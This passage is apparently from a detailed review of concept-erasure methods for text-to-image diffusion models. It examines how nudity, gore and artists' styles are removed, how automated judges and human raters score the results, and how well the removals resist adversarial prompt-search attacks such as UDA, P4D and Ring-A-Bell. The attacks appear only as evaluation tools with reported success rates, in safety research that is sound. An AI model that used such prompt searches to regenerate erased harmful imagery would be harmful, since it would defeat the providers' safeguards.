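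Lee and colleagues then used both judges to rank thirteen models, including the unedited one, on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts. The two rankings correlate at about 0.92. Lee and colleagues' own method ties for first place in NudeNet's ranking and is first in InternVL's. TraSCE, a method that steers the image during generation, changes rank the most, falling from fifth with NudeNet to eighth with InternVL.

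This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on NudeNet's accidental mistakes, such as confusing clothing with skin, but it isn't evidence that the ranking reflects what people find harmful. NudeNet and InternVL both count an exposed breast as a violation whatever the picture is for, so comparing their results can't reveal that this rule is too broad.

### How a judge's errors change the score of a removal method

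The effect of these errors can be worked out. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful pictures, $s$ the share of harmful pictures that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports

$$q = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose a method cuts the share of harmful pictures from 40% to 4%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful pictures ($s = 0.9$) and 10% of harmless ones ($f = 0.1$). The reported rate falls from 42% to 13.2%, so the method appears to have removed only 69% of the harmful pictures when it removed 90%. With this judge, the reported rate would be 10% even if the method removed every harmful picture.

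If $s$ and $f$ stay the same, a researcher who knows them can correct the result:

$$h = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Schramowski and colleagues made a rough correction of this kind by assuming that most of the images still flagged at their strongest setting were false alarms.

Removal changes the pictures, so it can also change the judge's error rates. For example, another method might reduce the share of harmful pictures only from 40% to 20%. It covers the body parts on the detector's list but leaves the sexual poses, so the detector now catches just a tenth of the remaining harmful pictures, while wrongly flagging a tenth of the harmless ones. The reported rate is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8$, or 10%. This method scores better than the other one even though it leaves five times as many harmful pictures.

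Farashah and colleagues' test of TEA on Flux suggests how large such effects may be. TEA removed a third of the nudity by NudeNet's count, but two-thirds by a vision-language model's count. If the vision-language model was right and NudeNet missed no nudity, NudeNet wrongly flagged 47% of the harmless pictures before the edit and 38% after it, so no single correction would fit both sets of pictures.

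A judge that makes no exceptions also gives better scores to methods that remove pictures people want to keep. Suppose that 30 out of 100 nude pictures are acceptable paintings and medical images. If a method removed only the other 70, as people wanted, a nudity detector would still report a rate of 30%. A method that removed all 100 would get a perfect score of 0%. The usual tests for damage wouldn't reveal this difference, because Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both run them on captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

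*Adversarial Nibbler* advises developers to have people check at least a subset of the images. For concept removal, that subset should include pictures from the edited model, because the judge may make different mistakes on them. It should also include both pictures the judge passed and pictures it flagged; otherwise nobody will notice the sexual poses that the detector no longer catches. The checkers also need instructions that let them rate a nude as acceptable. If their form defines all nudity as explicit, they will reproduce the detector's rule, and the judge will appear to match human opinion almost perfectly.

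## Does learning the concept from human feedback close the gap?

Kim and colleagues' method, Human Feedback Inversion, replaces the word for a concept with a soft token learned from pictures that people have rated. Removal methods such as safety guidance and Erased Stable Diffusion then use the token where they would otherwise use "nudity". In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the token usually lowered the share of pictures that an automatic judge classed as unsafe, sometimes by a lot. But the raters followed a guideline that counted every exposed female breast as nudity, even in a painting. The experiment therefore couldn't teach the model to distinguish a masterpiece from an explicit illustration, the example Kim and colleagues had used to criticise the use of words to define concepts.

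### From ratings to a token

The procedure starts with pictures from the original model. For nudity, Kim and colleagues used 100 prompts such as "a photo of a naked body". For each painter whose style they wanted to remove, they had ChatGPT write 50 prompts, then made 20 pictures from each prompt.

People then rate some of the pictures. They answer yes or no for each picture if the developer has a clear guideline. Otherwise, they rank several pictures by how strongly each shows the concept. Kim and colleagues used yes/no answers for nudity and rankings for bleeding and artists' styles.

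The answers train the reward model $r_\psi$, which scores a picture $x$. For yes/no answers, training reduces the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[(r_\psi(x) - y)^2\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater saw the concept and 0 if not. If two of five people say yes to a picture, the prediction with the smallest error is 0.4, so disagreement turns into a middling score.

A ranking of five pictures gives ten pairs. For each pair, the loss is

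$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r_\psi(x^+) - r_\psi(x^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $x^+$ is the picture that the rater ranked higher. If the reward model scores the two pictures 2 and 1, it gives the rater's order a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

The reward model can now score every picture, including those that nobody rated. The remaining step, inversion, looks for a vector $v$ that would lead the generator to produce the high-scoring ones:

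$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x|c)}\left[-r_\psi(x)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid v)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the original word, and $p_\theta(x \mid v)$ is the probability that the generator makes picture $x$ when $v$ replaces a word in the prompt. In practice, Kim and colleagues keep only the 50 top-scoring pictures and apply an existing technique, textual inversion. It adds noise to these pictures and adjusts only the token, leaving the generator unchanged, until the generator estimates the noise well. They ran 5,000 steps, starting from the word "nude", "bleeding" or "artist". They suggest that several tokens might reconstruct the pictures better, but in preliminary tests using several did more damage to unrelated pictures.

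A picture that divides the raters gets a middling score, so keeping only the top 50 usually excludes it. As a result, the token mostly reflects clear cases rather than the disputed ones, which are the cases a word handles badly.

### Safe self-Distillation Diffusion

A year earlier, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had introduced a removal method of their own, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion. It originally used words, but it works equally well with a soft token. The program trains a copy of the model, the student, to reduce

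$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v^*) - \text{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where "sg" means that training treats the second estimate as a fixed target. The student thus learns to respond to the token as if it had no prompt at all. In the earlier example, Erased Stable Diffusion trained the estimate for "nudity" to be −0.30, and this method would train it to be 0.10, the same as without a prompt. Classifier-free guidance then has no difference to amplify, so the word stops pulling the picture in any direction.

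A second copy, the teacher, follows the student slowly. After each training step, the program updates the teacher's weights $\theta^*$ as a moving average:

$$\theta^* \leftarrow m\,\theta^* + (1-m)\,\theta$$

The 2023 version sets $m$ to 0.999, so the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step. After 1,500 steps, the original weights still make up about 22% of the average. The teacher makes the half-finished pictures the student trains on, and because it lags behind the student, these pictures keep showing whatever the removal has missed so far.

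The developer releases the teacher and discards the student. In Kim and colleagues' 2023 example, when given the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", the student began to produce photographs, while the teacher still produced paintings, but without Van Gogh's style. With too much training, the student could also degenerate into producing geometric patterns or plain backgrounds.

Like Unified Concept Editing, the method changes only the cross-attention layers. Kim and colleagues' 2024 version also concentrates training on the middle of the generation process, where they found a prompt usually changes the noise estimate most.

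The 2023 experiments also tried removing all twenty terms on Safe Latent Diffusion's list. With "nudity" as the only target, the share of "<country> body" pictures that NudeNet's classifier called unsafe fell from 74.18% to 1.68%. With all twenty terms, it fell only to 12.62%. The difference was larger for Erased Stable Diffusion, where the share was 14.32% with one term and 47.38% with twenty. Kim and colleagues suspected that the directions of different concepts cancel out when a method subtracts them together, the same explanation that Xiang and colleagues later gave for safety guidance. Their remedy is to generate each training picture from a single term while the student learns to ignore the full list. This helped, but removing the full list still prevented nudity less well than removing the single word.

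### What the raters were told

The raters of nude pictures were adults, received about $5 and could tick any of five labels.

| Label | When it applied | Counted as nudity? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts | Genitals, anus or female breasts visible | Yes |
| Covered body parts, not safe | The same parts partly covered, in an improper context | Yes |
| Covered body parts, somewhat safe | The same parts partly covered, in an accepted setting such as a beach or an artwork | No |
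| Safe for children | No sexual suggestion | No |
| Weird, low quality | Picture too odd or blurry to judge | Left out |

Under this guideline, context matters only if the body parts are covered. Botticelli's Venus and a photograph in a guide to breast self-examination both count as nudity because they show a bare breast. A sexual pose in underwear also counts, although the word "nudity" might not cover it. The ratings could therefore widen the target beyond bare skin but couldn't exempt any picture that showed it.

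Kim and colleagues say they wanted to simulate a developer who has a clear rule. They give nudity as an example of a well-defined concept, for which yes/no answers are enough. This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they use an exposed body in a masterpiece as an example of a nuanced concept.

### Two figures for the same agreement

The five raters finished in under three hours. Kim and colleagues report their agreement as 0.4997 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.6702 by Randolph's. Both statistics have the form

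$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of answers that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. They differ in what they mean by chance. Randolph's kappa assumes that someone who guesses picks each of the $k$ categories equally often, so $P_e = 1/k$. Fleiss' kappa assumes that people guess in proportion to how often the raters actually used each category, so $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of answers in category $j$.

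If the answers were yes or no, Randolph's $P_e$ is 0.5, which gives the earlier figure of about 84% agreement. For Fleiss' kappa to be 0.4997 with the same agreement, $P_e$ must be about 0.67. This happens if about 79% of the answers were of one kind:

$$0.79^2 + 0.21^2 \approx 0.67$$

Two people who both say yes four times out of five will often agree by chance, and Fleiss' kappa discounts more of that agreement than Randolph's does. Both figures are valid, but Randolph's is closer to how often the raters agreed, while Fleiss' is closer to how well they told the two kinds of picture apart.

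The two figures together also imply that another rater would have agreed about 90% of the time when one gave the common answer, but only about 60% of the time when one gave the rare answer. Given prompts such as "a naked body", the rare answer was presumably "not nudity". The raters would then have agreed much more about what to reject than about what to accept, even with a written guideline. This calculation assumes that Kim and colleagues measured agreement on the yes/no classification, which they don't specify. If they used all five labels as categories, the same kappas would imply about 74% agreement.

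Most pictures probably had only one rater. The totals, 650 responses on 450 pictures, fit a design in which all five people judged the same 50 pictures and each judged 80 more alone. In that case, the agreement figures come from 50 pictures, and most of the training labels were each decided by one person.

Kim and colleagues also report that the guideline increased agreement among raters. But people who apply the same rule can agree without sharing a view of what is harmful. For example, a rater who saw nothing wrong with a nude statue still had to tick "exposed body parts".

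### Fewer unsafe pictures, but often more exposed ones

Kim and colleagues ran the "<country> body" test on each method twice, once with the word "nudity" as the target and once with the token. The table gives the rates from NudeNet's classifier (unsafe) and its detector (exposed).

| Method | Unsafe: word → token | Exposed: word → token |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 30.68% → 5.14% | 3.86% → 4.76% |
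| Safe Latent Diffusion | 58.08% → 42.98% | 9.84% → 15.58% |
| Semantic Guidance | 67.72% → 56.42% | 13.16% → 19.52% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 51.50% → 61.32% | 27.78% → 34.72% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 32.30% → 14.76% | 7.36% → 9.32% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention | 14.32% → 4.18% | 2.98% → 3.30% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, other layers | 11.30% → 2.42% | 2.00% → 1.16% |
| The same, stronger | 4.44% → 0.80% | 0.48% → 0.46% |
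| Safe self-Distillation Diffusion | 2.78% → 0.28% | 0.60% → 0.32% |

(Semantic Guidance is a relative of Safe Latent Diffusion that also steers each generation step.)

With Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, the number of unsafe pictures fell from 139 to 14 out of 5,000. Ordinary pictures changed little, with an FID of 17.0 for the token and 17.4 for the word. Stronger versions of Erased Stable Diffusion did nearly as well on nudity but had a worse FID.

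In six of the nine settings, though, the detector's rate was higher with the token. The increase for Erased Stable Diffusion on cross-attention is small enough to be chance, but the increase for Safe Latent Diffusion, from 492 to 779 pictures with exposed parts, is too large for that.

This is likely because the token represents a different mix of content from the word. The token's example pictures came from prompts that included "a sexy woman" as well as "nudity", and the raters also rejected covered bodies in improper contexts. Steering the model away from such pictures may reduce suggestive poses more than bare skin. The classifier would then register the improvement in poses while the detector still found bare skin.

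Kim and colleagues' own guideline treats any exposed genitals or female breasts as nudity, so by that standard Safe Latent Diffusion may have become worse at its task, even if people mind a sexual pose more than bare skin. The comparison isn't exact, because the detector also counts exposed buttocks, which the guideline does not.

Forget-Me-Not did worse with the token on both measures. It trains the model to give no attention to a particular word, but no user types the token. An edit aimed at the token's position in the prompt may therefore have no effect on a prompt containing "Japanese body". A learned token may describe the unwanted pictures better than "nudity" does and still be a poor way to target the prompts that produce them.

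### Would a second word have helped?

Kim and colleagues compare their token with a single word, which is a weak baseline. Preliminary tests in 2023 had already shown that negative prompts and safety guidance worked better against nudity when the target was "nudity, sexual". With those two words, the negative prompt left 20.44% of pictures unsafe, compared with 30.68% for "nudity" alone in the 2024 paper. The two papers appear to have used the same test, since they report identical rates for the unedited model and for Erased Stable Diffusion on cross-attention.

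The token brought the rate down to 5.14%, much lower than either phrase. But adding "sexual" achieved about two-fifths of that improvement without any raters. A longer and more careful description might have achieved more, or it might have been weakened by the cancelling effect of long lists. To show that human feedback captures something text can't, one would have to compare the token with the best description a developer could reasonably write.

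### Did the ratings help, or only the pictures?

Switching from a word to a token means that the target comes from pictures and that human ratings decide which pictures. To separate these two effects, Kim and colleagues learned another token from randomly chosen generated pictures, without ratings, and used it with Safe self-Distillation Diffusion.

The share of unsafe pictures was 1.74 percentage points higher with this token than with the rated token, and the share with exposed body parts was 0.04 points higher. Adding these differences to the main results gives the following rates.

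| Target | Unsafe | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The word "nudity" | 2.78% | 0.60% |
| Token from random pictures | 2.02% | 0.36% |
| Token from the rated selection | 0.28% | 0.32% |

The ratings account for about 70% of the improvement over using the word, as measured by the classifier. The detector results attribute nearly all the improvement to using pictures, with the ratings making a difference of about two pictures in 5,000. So the ratings helped with whatever the classifier responds to besides exposed body parts.

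It's less clear that this contribution required human judgement. A random selection includes blurry, distorted and only mildly suggestive pictures. The reward model selects clear examples, and a token learned from clear examples should be a better target however they are selected. Kim and colleagues could have scored the same pictures with NudeNet and used the top 50, but they didn't try this. They note that NudeNet and the reward model sometimes disagree, but they don't show that the disagreements affect which pictures the edited model produces.

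### Bleeding

Kim and colleagues thought a clear guideline for bleeding would be too difficult to write, so they had people rank pictures, five at a time, by how harmful the bleeding made them. They tested with I2P's prompts for shocking images and used the Q16 classifier to judge the results.

The unedited model had an offensive rate of 65.77%. Safe self-Distillation Diffusion lowered it to 30.84% with the word "bleeding" and to 23.36% with the token. Replacing the word with the token gave larger improvements for the negative prompt, from 45.79% to 24.65%, and Safe Latent Diffusion, from 46.14% to 29.56%. Only Forget-Me-Not did worse with the token, at 55.72% instead of 47.08%.

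These gains are large and fit the idea that people object to something broader than blood. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the pictures with the token contain less blood and also look less frightening, sometimes with the same composition. If people rank a mutilated face above a cut finger, a token learned from the highest-ranked pictures will capture horror as well as blood, so the ratings may well have produced a better target than the word did.

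However, Q16 can't separate blood from other offensive content, and some developers may not want a target that includes horror. The history teacher who needs a battle scene might prefer a method that removes gore but keeps frightened faces. Nobody tested whether the token still allowed acceptable blood, such as in a picture of a blood donation.

### Painters and photographs

A text-to-image model links an artist's name to more than a style. When Kim and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for paintings by Van Gogh without naming a subject, about half the results featured *The Starry Night*. When they used his name as the target for Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, many of the training pictures were portraits of Van Gogh. The token learned from human feedback produced fewer portraits and more pictures of various subjects in his style. That makes a better set of examples if an artist wants a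 developer to remove a style.

A method can also go too far and stop the model from producing paintings at all. Kim and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 pictures for each artist, from prompts such as "a painting of a violin in the style of Edward Hopper". They measured how often a version of CLIP picked the right artist out of ten, where chance is about 10%, and how often it classified the picture as a photograph. Lower is better for both.

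| Method and target | Van Gogh: style | Van Gogh: photo | Afremov: style | Afremov: photo | Hopper: style | Hopper: photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 95.9% | 2.9% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 2.2% |
| Negative prompt, name | 15.0% | 32.5% | 92.8% | 2.0% | 36.5% | 12.1% |
| Negative prompt, token | 17.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing, name | 66.4% | 4.0% | 44.7% | 2.0% | 51.5% | 3.3% |
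| Unified Concept Editing, token | 77.3% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 0.6% | 72.5% | 1.9% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, name | 45.0% | 15.9% | 13.5% | 25.4% | 64.4% | 7.2% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, token | 22.5% | 20.4% | 19.0% | 57.2% | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| Safe self-Distillation, name | 20.6% | 25.5% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| Safe self-Distillation, token | 9.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 19.8% | 27.9% |

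Combining the token with Safe self-Distillation Diffusion worked very well for Van Gogh. The classifier labelled the pictures as his no more often than chance, and only 5.1% of them looked like photographs, compared with 25.5% when the target was his name. Results were similar for Leonid Afremov. The combination worked less well for Hopper, with more than a quarter of the pictures meant to be paintings still coming out as photographs.

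Kim and colleagues measure undesirable pictures by adding the two percentages. By that measure, the token improved 17 of the 21 combinations of method and artist. Unified Concept Editing accounts for three of the four failures. It probably failed for the same reason that Forget-Me-Not failed with nudity. The test prompts contain the artist's name, but the edit changes how the model responds to a vector other than the name's.

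The other failure came from using Erased Stable Diffusion to remove Afremov's style. More than half of the resulting pictures looked like photographs, and the classifier recognised his style more often than before. A learned token evidently doesn't guarantee that a method will preserve painting in general.

Targeting the token instead of a name also affected pictures in other artists' styles. They changed less with Safe self-Distillation Diffusion but more with five of the other six methods.

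The ratings were rather loose. Fifteen people ranked pictures by how well the pictures represented the artist. The instructions told anyone who didn't know the artist to rank by "aesthetic preference", which might favour a good picture over a typical one. As a guide, the interface showed images whose captions contained the artist's name, and some of these may have been photographs of the artist's face.

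This may be why the ratings seem to matter less here than for nudity. Without them, the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the artist rose by 3.2 percentage points, and the share that looked like photographs rose by 1.4 points. If these figures refer to Van Gogh, a token learned from random pictures would score 12.7% for style and 6.5% for photographs, which would cover most of the difference between using his name and using the rated token. A token learned from real Van Gogh paintings, without ratings, did slightly worse on style than the one from random generated pictures. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the method should capture what the model already knows about a concept, and real paintings might teach it something new.

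### Nobody asked people about the results

The method starts with human ratings, but no human study evaluated the final pictures, not even in the long appendix to the 2024 paper. NudeNet, Q16 and CLIP produced all the main scores. Kim and colleagues write that human evaluation of removal is highly subjective, and they prefer CLIP's classification of artists partly because it doesn't depend on people. Their concern is reasonable, but avoiding human evaluation is odd for a method meant to bring a model closer to human judgement.

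ChatGPT 4o, rather than a human panel, compared the methods for each of the three painters. It ranked the combination of the token and Safe self-Distillation Diffusion first every time. It was given the methods' names along with the pictures, and changing the order of presentation reportedly made no difference.

ChatGPT's reasons were inconsistent. It described the winning pictures as the most realistic for Afremov, but as less realistic and more vibrant for Hopper. Kim and colleagues' measure counts a picture that looks like a photograph as a failure. So although ChatGPT's first choice matched theirs, for Afremov it praised something close to the fault they were trying to avoid.

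CLIP is also used at nearly every stage, including in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the reward model, Q16 and the artist classifier, but not in NudeNet. If two pictures look different to people but have nearly the same CLIP vector, the reward model will give them nearly the same score, however carefully people rated them. Evaluations that use CLIP could easily miss the same difference.

Other researchers could test the reward model if they had the ratings. Kim and colleagues said they would release the ratings with CLIP vectors in place of the pictures, to avoid publishing explicit images. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, they were still preparing the data in August 2024 and planned to publish it before the conference that autumn.

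### Could one token make an exception for Venus?

If raters had followed a different guideline, accepting nude paintings and medical pictures but rejecting pornography, the reward model might have learned to give Venus a low score, but the token would probably still have removed her.

The reason lies in the inversion step. The token learns what the 50 most objectionable pictures look like, and it never sees the acceptable ones. Imagine that two numbers describe each picture, one for bare skin and one for sexualisation. The rejected pictures are all at (1, 1), and Venus is at (1, 0). A token that represents the rejected pictures would point towards (1, 1). Removing everything in that direction from Venus, in the way that AdaVD subtracts a target, gives

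$$(1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) = (0.5, -0.5)$$

The picture now shows half as much of the woman's bare skin, although the raters had not objected to it. The token includes bare skin because the rejected pictures have it in common, even though acceptable pictures have it too.

A better target would be the difference between the rejected nudes and the accepted ones, which is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Subtracting this direction leaves Venus unchanged and turns the pornographic picture into a nude without the sexual element. Real token vectors have hundreds of numbers, and textual inversion does more than take an average, but the principle is the same. To learn an exception, textual inversion needs acceptable nudes as examples when it learns the token, and the removal method must be set up to preserve them.

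So a single vector could represent a nuanced judgement if the model represents sexualisation separately from nudity, and if sexualisation is what people object to. It would fail if the judgement depended on facts outside the picture, such as consent or the viewer's age, or if people objected to unrelated things that have no common direction.

A fair test would start with nude paintings, medical pictures, explicit drawings and clothed but sexual poses, and let people accept or reject each one without a rule that decides the answer in advance. After the removal, different people would judge new pictures from the edited model to check whether it had stopped making the kinds that the first group rejected and could still make the kinds they accepted. Kim and colleagues' results show that ratings can define the target of removal more precisely, but their experiment includes neither step.

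They do acknowledge that the method depends on good feedback and successful inversion, and that "significant disagreements in human feedback can compromise the learning process". They recommend careful data collection and reward modelling, which would help with careless answers. It would not help when raters sincerely disagree about an erotic painting, because the reward model would learn an average that may satisfy neither side.

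With safety guidance, a provider could learn separate tokens from different groups, such as parents and painters, and choose between them for each user. Safe self-Distillation Diffusion builds the token's effect into the weights, so the developer would have to train and distribute a separate model for each group.

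## Do reference images or vision-language models handle nuance better than words?

A picture can show distinctions that the word "nudity" leaves out, so several recent methods use example images to help define what to remove. Others measure how strongly an unwanted concept is present before suppressing it, or have a vision-language model inspect the result. In their developers' tests, these methods remove nudity more thoroughly than most older ones. But none of the four studies examined most closely below tested whether a model could keep one nude image while removing another that shows just as much of the body, and none asked people whether the remaining nudity was acceptable.

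### Reference images made from a word

Co-Erasing, a 2025 method, uses reference images as well as text to suppress a concept. According to *Beyond Text Prompts*, this covers more of the concept but can also suppress unrelated things that look similar. A picture of a gun, for instance, has a shape and a setting that other objects share. *Beyond Text Prompts* proposes its own method, TICoE, which is meant to avoid this by combining many wordings with a more detailed analysis of the images.

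The developer gives a keyword to GPT-5, which writes variations on it. For "church", these include "gothic church" and "church tower". The text encoder turns each wording into an embedding $e_i$, and each training step mixes them in random proportions:

$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The mixture always lies between the listed wordings, so training covers the meanings between them without going far outside them. The program also picks one of 200 reference images and adds noise to it. A small network combines the noisy image with two smaller copies to capture both details and overall layout. Training then uses the same target as Erased Stable Diffusion and pushes the model away from the mixed text.

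The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity after each method was used to remove it from Stable Diffusion 1.5. UDA and P4D are programs that search for prompts to bring back a removed concept.

| Method | Ordinary test prompts | UDA | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 37% | 71% | 85% | 31.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 56% | 90% | 90% | 35.0 |
| Co-Erasing | 18% | 56% | 56% | 36.6 |
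| TICoE | 8% | 42% | 40% | 32.8 |

Both methods that used images did better than the two text-only methods, although an attacker could still often recover nudity. The images may help a method reach more of the model's knowledge, but the method still targets the word "nudity" rather than a new definition of harm. The unedited Stable Diffusion made the images from the prompt "a photo of nudity", so they show what the model already links to that word.

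Much of the benefit may come from the extra wordings. When TICoE removed guns, UDA succeeded in 2% of cases. That rate rose to 16% without the image component and to 38% without the mixture of wordings. The comparison is rough, because the rate also varied between 12% and 26% when the number of wordings changed.

TICoE's tests also count it as a failure when the edited model produces an artistic nude. One of the nudity prompts asks for a painting of a female body by Artemisia Gentileschi, a Baroque painter, and another asks for a Greek goddess posing for a painter. The list of body parts that NudeNet detects in these tests also includes feet, armpits and bellies.

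### What happens to the camera?

*Beyond Text Prompts* points out that most tests for damage use COCO's captions of everyday photographs, few of which have much to do with the erased concept. The paper therefore adds a test of similar but distinct things. After removing guns, it checks whether a classifier still recognises the model's images of cameras, phones and umbrellas. After removing the tench, a freshwater fish, it checks dolphins, whales and goldfish.

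| Method | FID after removing guns | Cameras recognised after removing guns | Goldfish recognised after removing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 31.8 | 68.3% | 75.9% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 35.6 | 87.3% | 59.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.9 | 39.7% | 48.2% |
| TICoE | 30.9 | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Unified Concept Editing and Co-Erasing have almost the same FID, but one preserved more than twice as many cameras as the other, a difference that FID alone does not show.

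The paper didn't calculate such a score for nudity. Its sample pictures of yoga and showering suggest that some harmless scenes with bare skin survive, but people rarely disagree about yoga. For nudity, the equivalent of the camera would be a nude painting or a breast-examination guide, images that look like the target but that many people want to keep.

### Sixteen versions of "sexual"

A broad term such as "sexual" covers many kinds of picture, and a single vector may represent them poorly. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 16 vectors, called prototypes.

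The researchers start with 400 pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, with the concept in only one prompt of each pair. For example, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing". Stable Diffusion makes four pictures from each prompt, and CLIP turns every picture into a vector. Subtracting each vector without the concept from each vector with it gives 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 in total. A clustering program sorts these into 16 groups and takes the centre of each. Finally, they learn a sequence of soft tokens for each centre, so that the text encoder's output points in nearly the same direction as that centre.

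During image generation, the program finds the prototype closest to the user's prompt and steers away from it:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \beta\,(\epsilon_k - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and $\epsilon_p$ are the estimates for no prompt and for the user's prompt, and $\epsilon_k$ is the estimate for the chosen prototype. If no prototype is close enough, the last term disappears.

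On I2P, the share of images that Q16 classified as inappropriate fell from 35.6% to 5.2% overall, and from 54.5% to 1.7% for the sexual prompts. With the method of Gong and colleagues, which repeatedly finds and erases text embeddings, the shares were 8.5% overall and 8.6% for the sexual prompts.

Cai and colleagues compute the prototypes from differences between pictures, and they subtract clothed ones. In the earlier example with one number for bare skin and one for sexualisation, a pornographic picture is (1, 1) and an ordinary clothed one is (0, 0). Their difference, (1, 1), still includes bare skin, so suppressing it would affect Venus too. Subtracting acceptable nudes instead could isolate what people object to.

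The learned prototypes confirm that the method targets art. Cai and colleagues grouped the 16 prototypes by the words closest to each. Four represent explicit female nudity and another four artistic or stylised content. One of the artistic ones is closest to "sculpted", and another corresponds to black-and-white nude photography.

The prototypes for other concepts are better evidence of the model's own standard of harm. Five of the 16 for "illegal activity" concern graffiti and street art, with "mural" and "banksy" among the nearest words. Cai and colleagues suggest that captions in the training data often present graffiti as vandalism. Some prototypes for "harassment" are closest to smiles and laughter, and one for "violence" matches rugby and football. One for "shocking" is closest to "nollywood" (Nigeria's film industry), "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth".

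Few people would call Black History Month shocking, so this looks like a gap between the model's associations and human judgement. But those words have similarity scores below 0.1, compared with 0.23 for the strongest match, "lingerie", so the match could be little more than noise. The researchers' choice of prompts also influenced what the model drew. They don't show that this prototype changes pictures of Nigerians, which would need to be tested before concluding that the method harms them.

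A developer can inspect separate prototypes and could delete the "sculpted" one to allow statues, which isn't possible when a single vector represents everything sexual. Deleting it might not be enough, since a request for a marble Venus could then match one of the prototypes for general nudity. Cai and colleagues didn't try this.

### Before and after

VisualErase, by Xiang and colleagues, specifies what should replace each unwanted picture. For nudity, they used an editing model to paint clothes over the exposed parts of 109 explicit images, leaving the person, pose and scene unchanged. Training adds noise to the nude image and teaches the denoiser to recover the clothed one.

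Let $z$ be the latent of the nude image and $z'$ that of its clothed counterpart. The program makes a noisy version of the nude, $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and gives the denoiser this target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z'}{\sigma_t}$$

Suppose one number in the latent is 1 for the nude image and 0 for the clothed one. If $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and the noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 1.1. A normal denoiser should estimate the noise as 0.5, which gives back the nude image's value of 1. Here the target is instead 1.1 / 0.6, or about 1.83. Removing that much noise leaves 0, the clothed image's value.

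The program trains the denoiser towards this target with both the source image's prompt and an empty prompt. It also trains the model to treat the clothed images as the original model did. The empty prompt was crucial in an experiment on Van Gogh's style. The probe that uses no text still recovered the style in 66% of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained only with the image's prompt, compared with 2% when they trained only with an empty prompt.

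For nudity, the full method reduced that probe's success from 42.4% to 0%, while the FID rose only from 14.0 to 15.5. Some of the resulting images showed clothes, and others showed the body blurred, as if censored.

These results depend heavily on which judge is used. To avoid NudeNet's false alarms, Xiang and colleagues combined it with LlavaGuard and counted a picture only if explicit anatomy was recognisable. After UDA's attack on VisualErase, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases and the combined judge flagged none. Their examples support the change, since NudeNet had flagged armour, puppets and covered people. But the combined judge may miss some nudity. On 83 labelled pictures, it caught 15 of the 19 explicit ones and flagged none of the other 64. Xiang and colleagues had chosen its thresholds on those same pictures, so it may do worse on new ones.

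The combined judge is more accurate about anatomy but no closer to the distinctions people draw. It has no exception for art and its rule explicitly disregards suggestive composition, so it would count a painted Venus as a failure and a sexual pose in underwear as a success.

Even so, training on pairs could teach a model exceptions without words. People could sort a collection of nudes, and the developer could pair each rejected image with an altered version and each accepted image with itself. For an accepted image, $z'$ would equal $z$ and the target would reduce to $\epsilon$, the noise actually added. This is the same as ordinary training, so the model would learn to keep the picture.

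This might still fail when an image is very noisy. A pornographic photograph and a nude painting can then look almost identical to the denoiser, especially with an empty prompt. It would have to learn the same response to both, probably something between the responses that suit each. Xiang and colleagues' 109 pairs all add clothes, so their experiment doesn't show how serious this problem is.

### Suppress only what seems to be there

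Safety guidance uses the same strength setting however much of the unwanted concept the picture contains. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how strongly the concept is present at each step and suppresses it only above a threshold. The method is entirely text-based, but it adjusts to the picture being generated.

The estimate starts from a comparison of the three predictions that safety guidance also uses:

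$$P = \lVert \epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S \rVert^2$$

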